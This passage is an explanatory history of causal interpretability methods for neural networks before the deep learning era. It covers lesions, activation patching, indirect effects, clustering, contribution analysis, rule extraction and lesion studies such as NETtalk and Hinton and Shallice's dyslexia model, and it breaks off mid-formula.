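# Causal interpretability before the current wave of deep learning: what early methods did and how far they were automated

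## What makes an analysis of a neural network causal?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the general layout, but a training procedure sets the numbers that govern the steps, so nobody knows in advance how a trained network will produce its output. Interpretability is the study of how it does so. In some of this work, researchers record what happens inside the network and search for patterns. In causal interpretability, they also change one part of the network and see what happens to the output.

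In the 1970s, psychologists were already deleting parts of small simulated networks to study brain damage, and they called the deletions *lesions*. The early period of this work runs from those simulations to around 2016 to 2020, when interventions returned on much larger networks. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, place the first hints of the return in 2017 and 2018. They also argue that interest in automated causal methods did not take hold in the early decades, because networks were often small and simple enough to understand directly. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as "causal" and "automated".

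### Units, weights and training

A neural network is made of *units*, or neurons, each of which computes a single number, its *activation*. In the networks trained in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a smooth non-linear function. A connection with a weight of zero has no influence. The units are arranged in layers. Input units take their values from the data, output units give the answer, and the units in between are *hidden*.

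Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A *forward pass* computes the activations layer by layer, from input to output, and the error is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. A *backward pass* then goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule to compute how fast the error would change with each weight. The procedure, called backpropagation with gradient descent, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The task determines what the input and output units stand for, but what the hidden units stand for is determined during training, which produces no description of it.

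There is a sense in which a trained network has no secrets. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and compute every activation, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a mathematical treatment of interpretability, point out that we therefore already know all the low-level causal facts about it. The trouble is that a table of a million weights doesn't help anyone understand the network. Researchers want a shorter causal story, in which a few parts matter for a given behaviour and the rest can drop out. (With a dozen units, the full table may be short enough to serve as the story.)

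### Observing a unit and intervening on it

A researcher observes a unit by running the network on many inputs and recording the unit's activation, and intervenes on it by setting the activation to a value it would not otherwise have taken. Geiger and colleagues formally define an intervention as replacing the rule that computes a variable with a constant while leaving every other rule unchanged. The network then recomputes everything downstream of the unit from the new value, and everything upstream stays the same.

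A toy network shows why the difference between observing and intervening matters. It has three hidden units and one output, y = 2h₁ + h₂ + 0·h₃. Units h₁ and h₃ have identical incoming weights, so their activations are always equal. On input A, all three units are at 1, and y is 3. On input B, h₁ and h₃ are at 0.5 while h₂ stays at 1, and y is 2. Someone who only observes the network will see h₃ rise and fall with y exactly as h₁ does. But the outgoing weight of h₃ is zero, so setting h₃ to any other value on input A leaves y at 3.

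The same gap affects more elaborate kinds of observation, such as probing. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, for example whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. A probe on h₃ would be exactly as accurate as a probe on h₁. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) criticize probes in general because a representation may hold some information by coincidence, without the network using it.

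The idea of causation behind these analyses comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In his 1973 account, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred if C had occurred, and would not have occurred if C had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that when both events actually happened, the first condition is automatically true, so whether E depends on C is decided by the second.

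To evaluate such conditionals, Lewis holds the past fixed up to the point of the change. In a network, this means that the input and the earlier layers stay as they were. His rule excludes what he calls backtracking, which is inferring a different past from the change. For example, someone backtracks if they reason that had h₃ been 0.5, the input must have been B and y would have been 2, and wrongly conclude that y depends on h₃. An intervention on a unit leaves the input and earlier layers unchanged by construction, so the experimenter gets Lewis's kind of counterfactual without further argument.

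### The indirect effect

Lewis's condition is either met or not, so to measure the size of an effect, interpretability researchers borrow from causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause produces its effect through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Holding aspirin intake constant isolates the drug's direct effect. The indirect effect, through the aspirin, is harder to isolate because there is no variable to hold constant that would remove only the direct effect. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug.

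Counterfactuals about people are mostly thought experiments. For example, nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, because a patient who is treated no longer counts as untreated. Networks don't have this problem, as Vig and colleagues stress, because an experimenter can run the same network on the same input under any intervention, as often as necessary.

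In the notation of Mueller and colleagues, slightly shortened, the *indirect effect* of a mediator V on an output measure m, for an input x, is

IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

Here v is the value the mediator naturally takes on x, v′ is the replacement, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. The natural run comes first, so a positive number is the amount by which the intervention lowers the measure. (Pearl subtracts the other way round, which flips the sign and nothing else.) For the toy network on input A, with y itself as the measure:

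| Intervention | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Set h₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Set h₁ to 0.5, its value on input B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Set h₂ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Set h₃ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The row that sets h₁ to 0 measures what the output loses when the unit contributes nothing. The row that sets it to 0.5 measures how much of the difference between inputs A and B passes through the unit, which is all of it, since y is 3 on one and 2 on the other. Only the second is an indirect effect in Pearl's strict sense, which requires the replacement to be the value the mediator would take under some other input. Interpretability researchers use the term for both. This looser usage is convenient for a history because the same formula then covers a lesion from the 1970s and a current experiment.

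Vig and colleagues give a realistic example. After "The nurse said that", a language model assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. This change is the *total effect* of swapping the word, but measuring it doesn't identify which parts of the network produce it. To find the *indirect effect* of one neuron, they leave "nurse" in the sentence, set the neuron to the activation it has when the word is "man", and measure how much the ratio changes. They found that much of the effect passed through relatively few components.

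Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that known weaknesses of the counterfactual approach bias interpretability in predictable ways. One weakness is that it can miss causes when each is sufficient alone. Suppose an output unit switches on whenever h₁ or h₂ is on, and both are on. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, so both get an effect of zero, even though silencing both turns the output off. Lewis thought such cases elicit no clear judgement, so he did not use them to test a theory. They are harder to set aside when studying neural networks, where Mueller and colleagues describe redundancy as very common.

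The other weakness is that dependence does not always carry along a chain. Suppose unit a raises unit b from 0.2 to 0.6, and the output is on whenever b exceeds 0.1. Then b depends on a, and the output depends on b, because setting b to 0 turns the output off. But silencing a leaves the output on, because b only falls to 0.2. Lewis counted any chain of dependences as causation. A researcher who joins unit-by-unit effects into a diagram does the same, and in this network the diagram would show a route from a to the output even though silencing a does not change the output.

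### Four choices in every causal study

Researchers have to make several choices to apply the formula, including the mediator, which can be a unit, a connection, a whole layer, or a *direction* (a weighted combination of many units). A larger mediator isn't necessarily more informative. Replacing all three hidden activations of the toy network with their values from input B changes y to 2, the same result as running the network on input B.

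The replacement value matters just as much, as the two rows for h₁ show. Common options are zero, the unit's average over many inputs, its natural value plus random noise, and its value on a different input. Using one of the first three is called a *lesion* or *ablation*, and copying in the value from a different input is called *activation patching*.

A causal analysis also needs an output measure. This can be any single number, such as the network's error over a set of examples, the probability of one word, a ratio like the one for "he" and "she", or the activation of a later hidden unit. The result also depends on the choice of inputs. If h₁ is already at 0 on one input, setting it to 0 has no effect there, but it may still have an effect on other inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that effects measured on single inputs vary so much in practice that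 a component's effect is better treated as a random variable than as a fixed property.

The last part of the analysis is the search procedure, which determines which mediators to try. An exhaustive search over single units needs one forward pass per unit for each input, which takes little computation for three units but a lot for millions. Searching over every set of units takes far more, since three units form seven non-empty sets and a hundred form about 10³⁰. Researchers who care about combinations therefore have to take shortcuts, such as building a set greedily, one unit at a time.

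Another shortcut uses the backward pass, which can give the slope of the output measure with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying an activation's slope by the size of its change approximates the indirect effect. For h₁ this gives 2 × 1 = 2, which is exact because the toy output is a plain weighted sum. With non-linear units the approximation can be badly off. Mueller and colleagues class such gradient methods as technically not causal. That seems a little strict, since a slope is the limit of the effect per unit of change as interventions get smaller, but they are right that extrapolating from a slope is no substitute for making the change and measuring the result.

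### Three degrees of automation

A causal method can be "automated" in quite different senses. The least demanding is *automated measurement*, where a program carries out the interventions and records the effects. For the toy network, the program loops over three units and prints 2, 1 and 0.

In *automated selection*, an algorithm also picks out the parts that matter. For example, a rule that keeps every unit with an effect above 1.5 would keep only h₁. "Automated" here describes only the selection step, since a person may still have chosen the threshold, the mediators and the output measure.

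*Automated explanation* requires a system that states what the selected parts compute, for instance that h₁ responds to plural nouns. The effects alone can't provide this, because an effect of 2 measures how strongly y relies on h₁, not what makes h₁ active. Even now, when researchers find interpretable directions automatically, a human or a language model still has to label them, and Mueller and colleagues warn that labels in ordinary language can be imprecise and incomplete.

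A method can reach one degree without being designed to reach the next. For example, an engineer who wants a smaller network needs a program that measures how much each unit contributes and removes the units that contribute least, but doesn't need to know what those units compute.

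## How did researchers read small networks without intervening on them?

### Reading the weights

The most direct way to find out what a hidden unit does is to look at its weights. In their backpropagation paper, Rumelhart and colleagues describe a network small enough for this to work completely. It has to decide whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its midpoint, and it has two hidden units and one output, which makes 14 weights and three biases. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, the first hidden unit had these incoming weights:

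| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |

The second hidden unit had almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed.

Weights at mirrored positions cancel. On the symmetrical input 110011, the first unit receives 14.2 − 3.6 + 3.6 − 14.2 = 0, and its negative bias keeps it off. The second unit stays off for the same reason, so the output unit's positive bias turns it on, which signals symmetry. On 110010, the first unit receives 14.2, comes on and suppresses the output unit. When the first unit's sum is negative, the second unit comes on and suppresses the output unit instead.

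The sizes of the weights, in the ratio 1:2:4, also matter because they give each of the eight possible patterns on the left three inputs a different sum, which only the pattern's mirror image on the right can cancel. If the three weights on the left were equal, 100010 would also cancel, and the network would wrongly classify it as symmetrical.

This explains the whole network, and the explanation is causal even though nobody intervened. For example, we can predict the effect of a lesion from the weights. If the first hidden unit were stuck at zero, the network would classify 28 of the 56 asymmetrical inputs as symmetrical. This is because reversing an asymmetrical input flips the sign of the sum, so each hidden unit detects exactly half of these inputs.

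The network in the paper's other main example is harder to read. It stores two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", it has to switch on the output units for the right people. It has 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships, and each group feeds its own six hidden units. These feed a layer of 12 hidden units, then a layer of six, then 24 output units, for 576 connections in total.

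Only one person unit is on at a time, so the weight from that unit to a hidden unit shows how strongly the person drives the hidden unit. Rumelhart and colleagues plotted these weights and found that hidden unit 1 mostly separated the English from the Italians, unit 2 coded a person's generation, and unit 6 coded the branch of the family. The input does not encode these features explicitly, since it gives each person a separate unit. Most hidden units did not encode nationality, so each English person got nearly the same code as their Italian counterpart.

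Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, interprets the same network more fully. Unit 2 has an intermediate activation for people in the middle generation, and none of the six person units codes for sex. Hinton suggests that this is because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt has to be a woman). One of the six relationship units is devoted entirely to the sex of the answer. He also points out that one can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that its activity means "old", which avoids arguing about whether the network understands what "old" means.

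The researchers had changed the training to make this reading easier. After every update they shrank each weight by 0.2%, a technique called weight decay, so that a weight would stay large only if it kept reducing the error. Hinton reports that, as a side effect, two units sometimes develop the same pattern of weights, each at half the size, because two weights of w/2 have a smaller sum of squares (w²/2) than one weight of w (w²). The diagram would then show two weak units doing what one unit could have done.

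Mueller and colleagues call the 1986 paper arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study, and describe it as an inspection of every weight and activation. That description fits the symmetry detector better than the family trees network, where the named roles cover three of the six person units and one of the six relationship units. In higher layers, the weights connect hidden units to other hidden units, so a reader can interpret them only after labelling the layer below. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, grant that weight diagrams occasionally yield insights, but say they mostly show complex patterns that vary a lot between networks trained on the same problem.

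### Clustering the hidden activations

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights, so reading them one at a time was no longer practical. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe the network in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. Text moves through a window seven letters wide, with 29 input units for each position, or 203 in total. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. The output units represent features of the middle letter's sound, such as voicing, along with stress and syllable boundaries. The version Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95% of sounds right on the 1,000 most common English words.

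Sejnowski and Rosenberg first recorded the hidden activations. On average, about 20% of the hidden units were highly active for a given input, and most of the others had little or no activation. The researchers could label a few units, including one that responded only to vowels, but most units took part in several regularities. This is a *distributed representation*, in which each item activates many units and each unit helps to code many items. The researchers therefore compared whole patterns of activation.

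For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as /k/, the researchers averaged the activation of each hidden unit over every occurrence in the training words. With 79 pairings and 80 hidden units, this gave 79 lists of 80 averages. A standard clustering program measured the distance between each pair of lists, then repeatedly merged the closest lists or groups until all of them were in one tree. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Within the vowels, the next most important factor was the letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

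The researchers repeated the analysis on networks trained from three different random starts. The weights were completely different, and they could not find units with the same function in different networks. But the trees were the same apart from some details.

To see why, consider how training begins. Hinton points out that the procedure is deterministic, so two units in a layer with the same connections and the same initial weights would stay identical forever. Random initial weights break the tie, and they also determine which unit ends up with which job. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the error gives no reason to prefer one arrangement over another. Units can also divide the work differently. Here are invented activations for three sounds in two networks with two hidden units each:

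| Sound | Network 1: unit 1 | Network 1: unit 2 | Network 2: unit 1 | Network 2: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /b/ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| /p/ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| /a/ | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In network 1 the second unit never changes, while in network 2 both units change. Yet the distances are the same in both networks: 0.1 between /b/ and /p/, 0.4 between /p/ and /a/, and 0.5 between /b/ and /a/. A clustering program would therefore draw the same tree for each. Distances can agree across networks because the networks share a task, and the task strongly affects which inputs need similar treatment. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that researchers should look for a network's stable properties in groups of units. A causal finding about one numbered unit may not carry over even to a second training run on the same data.

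A tree of distances can still mislead because it counts every hidden unit equally, while the output depends on some units far more than others. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* tested clustering on a NETtalk-style network with 300 hidden units that pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly. The tree's broad categories looked sensible, but it placed the irregular word "give" among words like "gibe", and "pint" among words like "tint". From the tree, the network appeared to have learned the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel but not the exceptions, even though it pronounced them correctly. Exception words still fell in the wrong clusters when Bullinaria used only 30 hidden units, so the network's size was not the main cause.

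Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, had the same problem with individual words. The first three directions accounted for only about 24% of the variation with 300 hidden units and about 38% with 30, so a plot of two or three directions left out most of the variation.

Bullinaria then tried discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates categories chosen in advance. On 160 words it separated long from short "i" sounds perfectly, but it did just as well when he assigned the words to the two groups at random. In a space of 300 dimensions, 160 points are so sparse that some direction will separate almost any grouping. The same objection applies to probes, in addition to the one about unused information.

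Around 1990, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman also applied clustering and principal components to recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back in as input at the next step. In a network trained to predict the next word of simple sentences, the hidden activations clustered by lexical category, such as noun and verb. A recurrent network's activations depend on earlier words as well as the current one, which makes comparisons harder to control. Mueller and colleagues note that Elman's analyses relied on carefully crafted datasets.

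### Multiplying activations by weights

In 1989, Sanger proposed *contribution analysis*, which uses the outgoing weights that clustering ignores. Shultz and Elman define a contribution as the activation of a unit, times its weight to an output unit, times the sign of the output's target. A contribution is therefore small if the unit is barely active or the weight is small. The sign makes a contribution positive if it pushes the output towards the right answer.

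Of the methods here, this one comes closest to a lesion. Apart from the sign, a hidden unit's contribution equals the change in the output unit's total input if the hidden unit's activation were set to zero and every other activation stayed the same. In the earlier toy network, y = 2h₁ + h₂ + 0·h₃ with all units at 1, the contributions are 2, 1 and 0, the same as the effects of silencing each unit. The two no longer match when a hidden unit also acts through other hidden units, because the contribution counts only the unit's direct connection to the output.

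Sanger calculated contributions for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input in a small version of NETtalk, and ran principal component analysis on slices of the result. Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add hidden units as they learn and have connections that skip layers. In one experiment, they trained three networks to classify the sum of two digits as greater than, less than or equal to a third number. Two components emerged in all three networks: one ran from "less than" through "equal" to "greater than", and the other separated equal from unequal. The hidden unit mainly detected equality, since the units already add up their inputs.

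The method worked less well on a harder problem, telling apart two interlocking spirals, for which earlier networks of this kind had needed 12 to 19 hidden units. Shultz and Elman found the full plots difficult to interpret, so they mostly examined the points with extreme scores. These points showed that the networks used the symmetry of the spirals, but they suspected that multiplying by the sign of the target had hidden part of the solution.

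### Extracting rules and trees

Rule extraction replaces the network with a more readable description, such as a set of if-then rules. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives an example with five true-or-false inputs and a single output unit. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the unit comes on if the weighted sum exceeds 9. One rule is that the unit comes on whenever x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false. The sum is then at least 10, because neither of the remaining inputs can lower it. This rule and two similar ones describe the unit completely.

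Finding such rules is a search problem. A rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ rules, which is 243 for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for 20. Some methods reduced the search by limiting the number of conditions in a rule. Others extracted rules for each hidden and output unit separately and then combined them, which usually took less computation. These unit-by-unit methods had to assume that each unit acts like an on-off switch, and Craven observes that their rule sets tend to grow with the network even when the function it computes gets no more complicated.

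Trepan, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik present in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoids searching for rules inside the network. It builds a decision tree by asking the network to classify inputs, many of which the algorithm makes up:

1. Run the training examples through the network and label each with the network's answer, whether or not it is correct.
2. Start with a single node. If it has fewer than 1,000 examples, construct additional inputs with realistic feature values and have the network classify them.
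3. Find the test on one feature that best separates the classes. Then try adding conditions to make an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
4. Make a branch for each outcome. On each branch, construct inputs that satisfy every test on the path so far, and have the network classify those too. If nearly all of them get the same class, stop there.
5. Otherwise, put the branch in a queue. Expand next the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where *reach* is the share of cases that arrive at the node and *fidelity* is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network.
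6. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree has 15 internal nodes.

Craven gives an example of how Trepan constructs an input. To reach a certain node, the input must have x₁ above 0.4 and either x₁ below 0.6 or x₂ true. If x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ is equally likely to be true or false, the two alternatives have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2 given that x₁ is above 0.4. Trepan chooses between them in that proportion, so it chooses the second with probability 3/5. When it chooses the second, it sets x₂ to true, draws a value for x₁ above 0.4, such as 0.65, and passes the result to the network.

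Under the priority rule in step 5, a node that receives 40% of cases with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, while one that receives 10% of cases with 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so Trepan expands the second node first. The rule lets Trepan use its limited number of nodes where they could correct the most disagreement.

Trepan does intervene, then, but only on the inputs, so the network's answers show total effects and not indirect ones.

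For his thesis, Craven ran a later version with at least 10,000 cases per decision and a limit of 31 internal nodes. He measured fidelity on examples that Trepan had not used:

| Task | Average weights and biases | Fidelity | Average internal nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 267 | 96.0% | 10.7 |
| Congressional voting | 673 | 96.8% | 11.5 |
| Gene promoters | 2,277 | 89.1% | 11.7 |
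| NETtalk, stress only | 2,342 | 91.0% | 26.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 2,641 | 94.1% | 9.0 |
| Telephone faults | 10,839 | 89.3% | 9.5 |

The telephone figure is for a combination of 20 networks, yet its tree is one of the smallest, so tree size did not simply follow network size. Fidelity suffered instead, since the telephone and promoter trees disagree with their networks on more than one example in ten. On the NETtalk task, a competing algorithm that learned trees directly from the training data was more accurate than Trepan, at 85.3% against 83.9%. Craven attributes this largely to the limit on tree size, but the competitor's trees averaged 137 internal nodes, which is a lot to read. Mueller and colleagues report that as networks grew, rule and tree extraction stopped giving explanations that people could easily interpret, though they don't say at what size.

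A larger tree would not show what a network's hidden units do or which of its parts the network relies on, even if the tree matched the network on every input. Craven and Shavlik point out that Trepan would work equally well on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new input with stored examples and has no hidden units.

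## What did researchers learn by damaging networks?

Clustering, contribution analysis and rule extraction examine a network without changing it. Researchers who damaged networks borrowed their method from the study of brains, and at first they asked the same questions as brain researchers.

The psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats in mazes and other tasks, destroyed part of the cerebral cortex (the outer layer of the brain), and measured what the rats remembered or how fast they learned something new. *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930) reported that small lesions had no effect or only a very brief one, and that cutting the connections between areas of the cortex rarely produced symptoms. Larger lesions usually caused some loss of memory. In some experiments the loss was proportional to the lesion's size and, within wide limits, did not depend on its location. Lashley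 was arguing against a popular theory that each habit has its own fixed line of nerve cells from the sense organs to the muscles, which implied that a small cut in the right place should abolish the habit.

Lashley expressed these results as two principles, which W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* explains. *Equipotentiality* is the apparent capacity of any intact part to take over functions lost with another part. *Mass action* means that performance on a complex function can fall in proportion to the size of the injury. The evidence was more mixed than these principles suggest. Lashley and Wiley acknowledge in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* that some capacities depend on one area in an all-or-nothing way. Thomas (1970) reanalysed Lashley's memory data by the size and place of each lesion in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, and found that damage to the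 parietal cortex seemed to cause deficits regardless of the lesion's total size.

Lashley also saw two possible explanations for his main result. The cells for a habit might be specialised but scattered evenly across the cortex, or there might be no specialised cells at all. In an artificial network, the experimenter knows how the memories are stored and can check what lesions would reveal about that storage.

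### Lesions in an associative memory

In *Variations on a Theme by Lashley* (1978), C. C. Wood ran this kind of check by lesioning an associative memory that James Anderson, Jack Silverstein and two colleagues had published the year before. In such a network, a pattern of activity over one group of model neurons (the cue) produces an associated pattern over another group (the response). Anderson had set out the basic scheme in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (1972). Each memory is a pattern over the whole group, and storing it changes every weight in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons that weight connects, so all the memories share the same weights.

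A small invented example shows what lesions can do to a memory of this kind. It has four input neurons and stores two cues, each with its own response. Before any damage, each cue produces its response at a strength of 1. After a lesion, the strength is the sum of the squares of the cue's surviving activations:

| Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Neurons removed | Strength of response 1 | Strength of response 2 |
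|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | Any one | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | Any two | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.3, 0.9, 0.1, −0.3 | The first | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.3, 0.9, 0.1, −0.3 | The second | 0.91 | 0.19 |

(Lesions can also make some of the wrong response leak in, which the table leaves out.)

With the even cues, the network follows both of Lashley's principles, since only the number of missing neurons matters. With the uneven cues, removing the first neuron nearly erases one memory and spares the other, while removing the second does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this a *double dissociation* and have often taken it as evidence that two functions have separate modules, but here the storage rule is the same in all four rows.

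Wood's experiments seemed to show that a distributed network could produce double dissociations. But Bullinaria says in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the network was very small, and that researchers have since attributed the effect mostly to individual neurons acting as modules. With the uneven cues, for example, the first neuron alone contributes 0.81 of the strength of response 1. No single neuron can contribute that much if a cue is spread fairly evenly over thousands of neurons.

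The parallel with Lashley was also open to question, as the title of P. Dean's 1980 comment, *Recapitulation of a Theme by Lashley?*, suggests. The network's designers did not regard it as a faithful copy of a brain either. In *Reply to Grossberg*, Anderson and Silverstein (1978) called its approximations oversimplifications that let them discuss a few aspects of a very complex system. These oversimplifications limit what we can learn about rats from Wood's lesions. They matter less for testing the method, since an inference from lesions to organisation should work on a simple system if it works on a complicated one.

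### Noise, precision and relearning

Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested how much damage NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, could tolerate after training. They added a different random number to each weight, without removing any units or connections, and measured the percentage of speech sounds the network still got right. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, even though the average size of a weight was only 0.8. Larger changes reduced performance gradually.

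One reason for this tolerance is that independent errors partly cancel. A hidden unit in NETtalk receives input from seven active units at a time, one for each letter in the window, plus a constant. If all eight weights were off by 0.5 in the same direction, the unit's total input would be off by 4. With random errors, it would typically be off by only about 0.8.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg used the result to estimate how much information the network held. The network tolerated noise that changed each weight by 0.25 on average, and almost all the weights lay between −2 and 2, so about 16 distinct values, or four bits, per weight would be enough. The whole network would then need about 80,000 bits, while the training dictionary needed nearly 2,000,000. The network therefore could not have memorised the dictionary word by word, and must have exploited regularities in English spelling.

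They also concluded that no single unit or connection was essential. The noise test supports this only indirectly, because a unit with slightly wrong weights can still mostly work, and testing whether a unit is essential requires removing it.

In another test, the researchers damaged the weights by up to 1.2 in either direction and trained the network again. It improved much faster than it had from the same level of performance during its original training. Presumably the damaged weights were still fairly close to a good solution, and closer than the weights had been at that level the first time.

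Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had reported similar tolerance and fast recovery in 1986 in a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on or off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. It had learned to turn 20 three-letter words into patterns of 30 features of meaning, through 20 intermediate units. After damaging the weights, they retrained the network on most of the words, and it also improved on the words they had left out. This is possible because the words share weights, so repairing a weight for one word can help another.

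They also removed intermediate units one at a time. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, report that only 1.4% of the network's responses were then wrong, and that 59% of the wrong responses were the exact meaning of some other word. These words resembled the correct one in spelling or meaning more often than chance would predict. Removing single units could also show what each one contributes, but these figures pool the results for all the units. The kind of error attracted attention because it resembled something neuropsychologists had seen in patients.

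### Reading errors in a damaged network

People with *deep dyslexia*, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, sometimes make semantic errors, reading a word aloud as another word with a related meaning, such as "ocean" for RIVER. Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as "white" for WHILE, and mixed errors, such as "skirt" for SHIRT. Because a visual error suggests a fault early in reading and a semantic error a later one, most explanations assumed damage in several places. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, tested whether damage in a single place could cause all three kinds of error.

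Their network had 28 input units, each standing for a letter in a particular position, which fed 40 intermediate units. These fed 68 semantic units, each standing for a feature such as "has-legs" or "found-on-farms". Sixty *clean-up* units received the semantic units' activations and sent signals back to them. The network had only a random quarter of the possible connections between layers, plus some direct connections among semantic units for related features, for a total of about 3,300.

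Hinton and Shallice chose 40 short words, eight from each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. They gave each word about 15 semantic features by hand. Words in the same category tended to share features, but words with similar spellings were no more likely to have similar meanings. To process a word, the network held the letters fixed and updated all its other units seven times. They trained the network for about 1,000 passes through the words, until every semantic unit ended within 0.1 of its correct value.

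The repeated updates let the network correct a pattern that starts out only roughly right. Each word's meaning becomes an *attractor*, a pattern that nearby patterns move towards, and the patterns that end up there form its *basin of attraction*.

After training, Hinton and Shallice removed a random share of the units in one layer or of the connections between two layers, or added noise to the weights. They made ten lesions of each type, over a range of severities, and presented all 40 words after each. A damaged network rarely produces a word's features exactly, so they compared its output with every word. They treated the semantic activations and each word's features as lists of 68 numbers and computed the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional. They counted the word with the highest cosine as the response if its cosine was above 0.8 and at least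 0.05 higher than any other word's. Otherwise they counted an omission. For example, if a word has 15 features and the network activates only ten of them and nothing else, the cosine is √(10/15), or 0.82, which is just above the threshold. If it activates only nine, the cosine is 0.77 and the result is an omission.

Hinton and Shallice sorted the wrong responses into four groups. For CAT, "cot" is a visual error because the words share a letter, "dog" is semantic because both are animals, "rat" is mixed, and "mug" is unrelated. Under these rather loose definitions, 36% of all pairs of different words are visually similar and 18% are semantically similar, so even random responses would include many errors that look meaningful. They therefore checked whether the ratio of each other type of error to unrelated errors was higher than expected by chance.

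By this test, visual, semantic and mixed errors were all more frequent than chance after every type of lesion but one. The exception was damage to the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units, which the network tolerated best. Plaut and Shallice later rebuilt the network, with minor changes, and obtained these figures for lesions that left between 15% and 85% of responses correct:

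| Damaged connections | Errors per 100 words presented | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 3.8 | 30.3% | 36.5% | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| Intermediate to semantic units | 2.2 | 8.1% | 46.5% | 41.9% | 3.5% |
| Clean-up to semantic units | 1.0 | 6.1% | 61.2% | 32.7% | 0% |
| Random responses | – | 29.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 52.2% |

The share of visual errors in the top row is almost the same as for random responses, but the damaged network made 3.6 visual errors for each unrelated one, compared with about 0.6 for random responses. As one might expect, moving the damage closer to the semantic units reduced the share of visual errors and raised the share of semantic ones. Surprisingly, visual errors occurred even after damage within the clean-up system, which has no direct contact with the letters.

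The evidence at that location is thin, though. The network was tested on 40 words after each of 20 lesions at six levels of severity, which makes 4,800 presentations, so the third row is based on about 49 errors, of which three were purely visual. Most of the network's failures were omissions, and Plaut and Shallice acknowledge that patients generally make errors much more often.

Mixed errors needed a further check, because some visual errors will also be semantically similar by coincidence, and the reverse. If V and S are the numbers of purely visual and purely semantic errors, and v and s are the chances that two words are visually or semantically similar, coincidence should produce about

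V × s/(1 − s) + S × v/(1 − v)

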